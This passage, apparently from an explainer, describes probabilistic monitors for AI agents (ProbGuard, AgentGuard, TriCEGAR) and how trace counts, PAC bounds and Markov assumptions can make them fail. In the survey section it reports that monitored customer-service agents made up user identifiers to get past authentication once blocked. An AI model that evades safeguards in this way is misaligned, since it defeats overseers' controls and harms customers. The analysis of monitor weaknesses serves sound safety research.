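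The second test used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks and hand-written rules but contains no language model. Some traffic rules set a deadline, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light, so Wang and colleagues added a countdown to the state. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. In three of the seven scenarios, the warning came less than a second ahead, and the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to run. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead but required a threshold of 0.7, at which the false alarm rate was 100%.

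### Learning the model during operation

ProbGuard learns its chain before the agent goes into use, whereas AgentGuard (Koohestani, 2025) keeps updating its model while the agent works. The model is an MDP whose actions are the agent's tools and whose outcome probabilities come from counts of observed transitions. The developer lists the states and actions in a configuration file and adds a function call that logs each transition. A background process updates the counts and regularly passes the model to Storm.

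Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs with 14 tools and moves between states such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". Storm can compute the probability of a successful fix or the expected number of steps left. A very high expected number of steps suggests that the agent is repeating steps without making progress. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no measurements of how often its alerts are right or whether they prevent failures.

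*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written states with a decision tree learned from logs. The tree groups situations by which tool the agent calls next, for instance by separating those in which it has already written a file. The paper tests this on a simple agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 traces of random file operations and 1,000 test traces with anomalies added. The system detected traces of unusual length and traces with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms about the balance. It doesn't yet include a planned step for splitting groups that are too coarse. Grouping by the next tool may also group a harmless situation with a dangerous one, such as an agent about to overwrite a scratch file and one about to overwrite a system file.

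Both systems query the maximum probability of success, and TriCEGAR also queries the minimum probability of failure. These are the probabilities for an agent that always picks the best tool. Suppose a coding agent's work fails with probability 0.6 if it skips the tests and 0.1 if it runs them. If the agent skips the tests three times out of four, its actual probability of failure is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.475. An alarm set to go off when the minimum exceeds 0.3 would not go off, because the minimum is 0.1. The cautious bound on failure is the maximum, here 0.6, although Koohestani and colleagues describe bounds like the minimum as conservative. The logs also show how often the agent picks each tool, which is enough to compute the actual probability of 0.475.

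### How many traces a guarantee needs

In the stove example, the robot stayed away too long in 4 of 8 absences. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of staying away too long is 0.16 to 0.84. Even if the other estimate is exactly right, the probability of remaining safe after leaving the kitchen could therefore be from 0.12 to 0.80, a range that includes the threshold of 0.7.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of observations that is always enough to estimate a probability to within ε, except with probability at most δ:

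n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, the formula gives ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 visits to the state in question. If the agent enters that state once in every twenty traces, this takes about 369,000 traces. Estimating one probability in each of eight states, with 95% confidence in all eight together, takes 28,842 visits per state by the union bound. With only 30 visits to one state, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.25 at the same confidence.

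Small errors in transition probabilities can cause a large error in the final result, a problem that Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020) address in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*. Suppose a car leaves its current state with probability 0.001 per step and half of these exits are crashes, so it eventually crashes with probability 0.5. If the crash probability per step is estimated as 0.0006 instead of 0.0005, and the probability of other exits is unchanged, the calculated probability of an eventual crash is 0.0006/0.0011 = 0.545. The error in this result is about 450 times the error in the per-step probability.

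Bazille and colleagues derive bounds on the error in the final result. ProbGuard uses these bounds to give a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random traces, the computed probability is within ε of the true one. Wang and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so if the computed safety probability is 0.86, the true value could still be 0.76.

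For the household chains, the guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 traces. It is not achievable for driving, because the car stays in the same symbolic state in more than 99.9% of steps and small errors may grow by a factor of 10 million or more. Wang and colleagues therefore use plain counts for driving, without adding 1. Plain counts need only 185 to 1,016 traces, but the guarantee then covers only the property the monitor checks. (Hoeffding's formula gives the lower number for ε = 0.1.) They used 30 traces in all their experiments and acknowledge that this is too few for any of these guarantees.

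The guarantee also assumes that the traces are independent and come from the same process as later runs. The household agent ran at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose the most likely token. Thirty runs of one task may therefore be nearly identical and contain much less information than 30 independent runs. The most important assumption is that the agent is a Markov chain over the chosen symbolic states. If it is not, more traces cannot restore the guarantee.

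### An agent acts on its whole history

In the formal model of *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), an agent's state is its entire history of interactions. A symbolic state merges all histories that agree on whether a few statements are true. Suppose half of the robots that leave the kitchen have noted in their context that they must go back, and return in time with probability 0.9, while the other half have not and return with probability 0.1. The chain assigns both groups a probability of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, ProbGuard interrupts the first group unnecessarily, and with a threshold of 0.3 it lets the second group continue. Adding a statement about the note would distinguish the groups, but somebody has to think of it, and each new statement can double the number of states.

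*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes a way to test the assumption. Its program, TraceToChain, fits one chain in which the next step depends only on the current state and another in which it also depends on the previous state. It compares the two with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A second test compares the predicted and observed times to success.

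The researchers generated 15 sets of traces in which the last two states mattered. The comparison of chains rejected the simple chain for all 15, while the test of success times rejected it for none. A chain can therefore predict when an agent finishes but be wrong about the steps it takes. But the comparison checks only one step further back. If an agent reads an instruction on a web page and acts on it fifty steps later, the last two symbolic states may contain no sign of the instruction. All the traces in these tests were also synthetic, and the paper states that the results don't prove that real agents' traces are Markov.

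Another check tests whether repeated runs are independent. If they are, an agent that succeeds in 72% of runs succeeds five times in a row with probability 0.72⁵ = 0.19. If five successes in a row are much more common than that, the runs share some hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task.

Interventions change the history too. ProbGuard learns its chain from agents that have received no warnings, so after the first warning its probabilities describe a different situation. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of another kind of monitor, which blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handle transactions for customers. In most settings, the agents still finished fewer than one task in twenty correctly and without a violation. They found other unsafe routes, such as making up user identifiers to get past authentication.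 Traces from before the blocking might contain few such routes, and a chain learned from those traces would underestimate the probability of these routes.

A new model version, prompt or tool can make the old counts obsolete, as a change of light did with TaxiNet's error rates. An agent that enters a certain state 100 times a day would need six months to collect 18,445 new visits, and its developer may well have updated it again by then. AgentGuard adds new transitions continuously, but a long record from the old version would make its estimates slow to change, as happened with KAMI.

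### Few studies so far

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies published since 2022 on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Thirteen rely mainly on temporal logic and only one, ProbGuard, on probabilistic models. They name AgentGuard, which their original search missed, as the only other case of probabilistic model checking for agents' plans. TriCEGAR would be a third, so such work is somewhat more common than they report but still very rare.

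*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer approach that doesn't need a Markov chain. It checks an agent's actions against a formal security policy when some of the checks, such as a detector for personal data, are unreliable. The method computes an upper limit on the probability of a violation that holds however the errors are correlated. Two detectors that each miss 10% of cases would both miss the same 1% if their errors were independent, but they may fail on the same documents, so the limit has to be 10%. On benchmarks with agents that use a command line or other tools, the method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier ones. The limit depends on the detectors' error rates, which someone has to measure on the kind of data the agent will handle.
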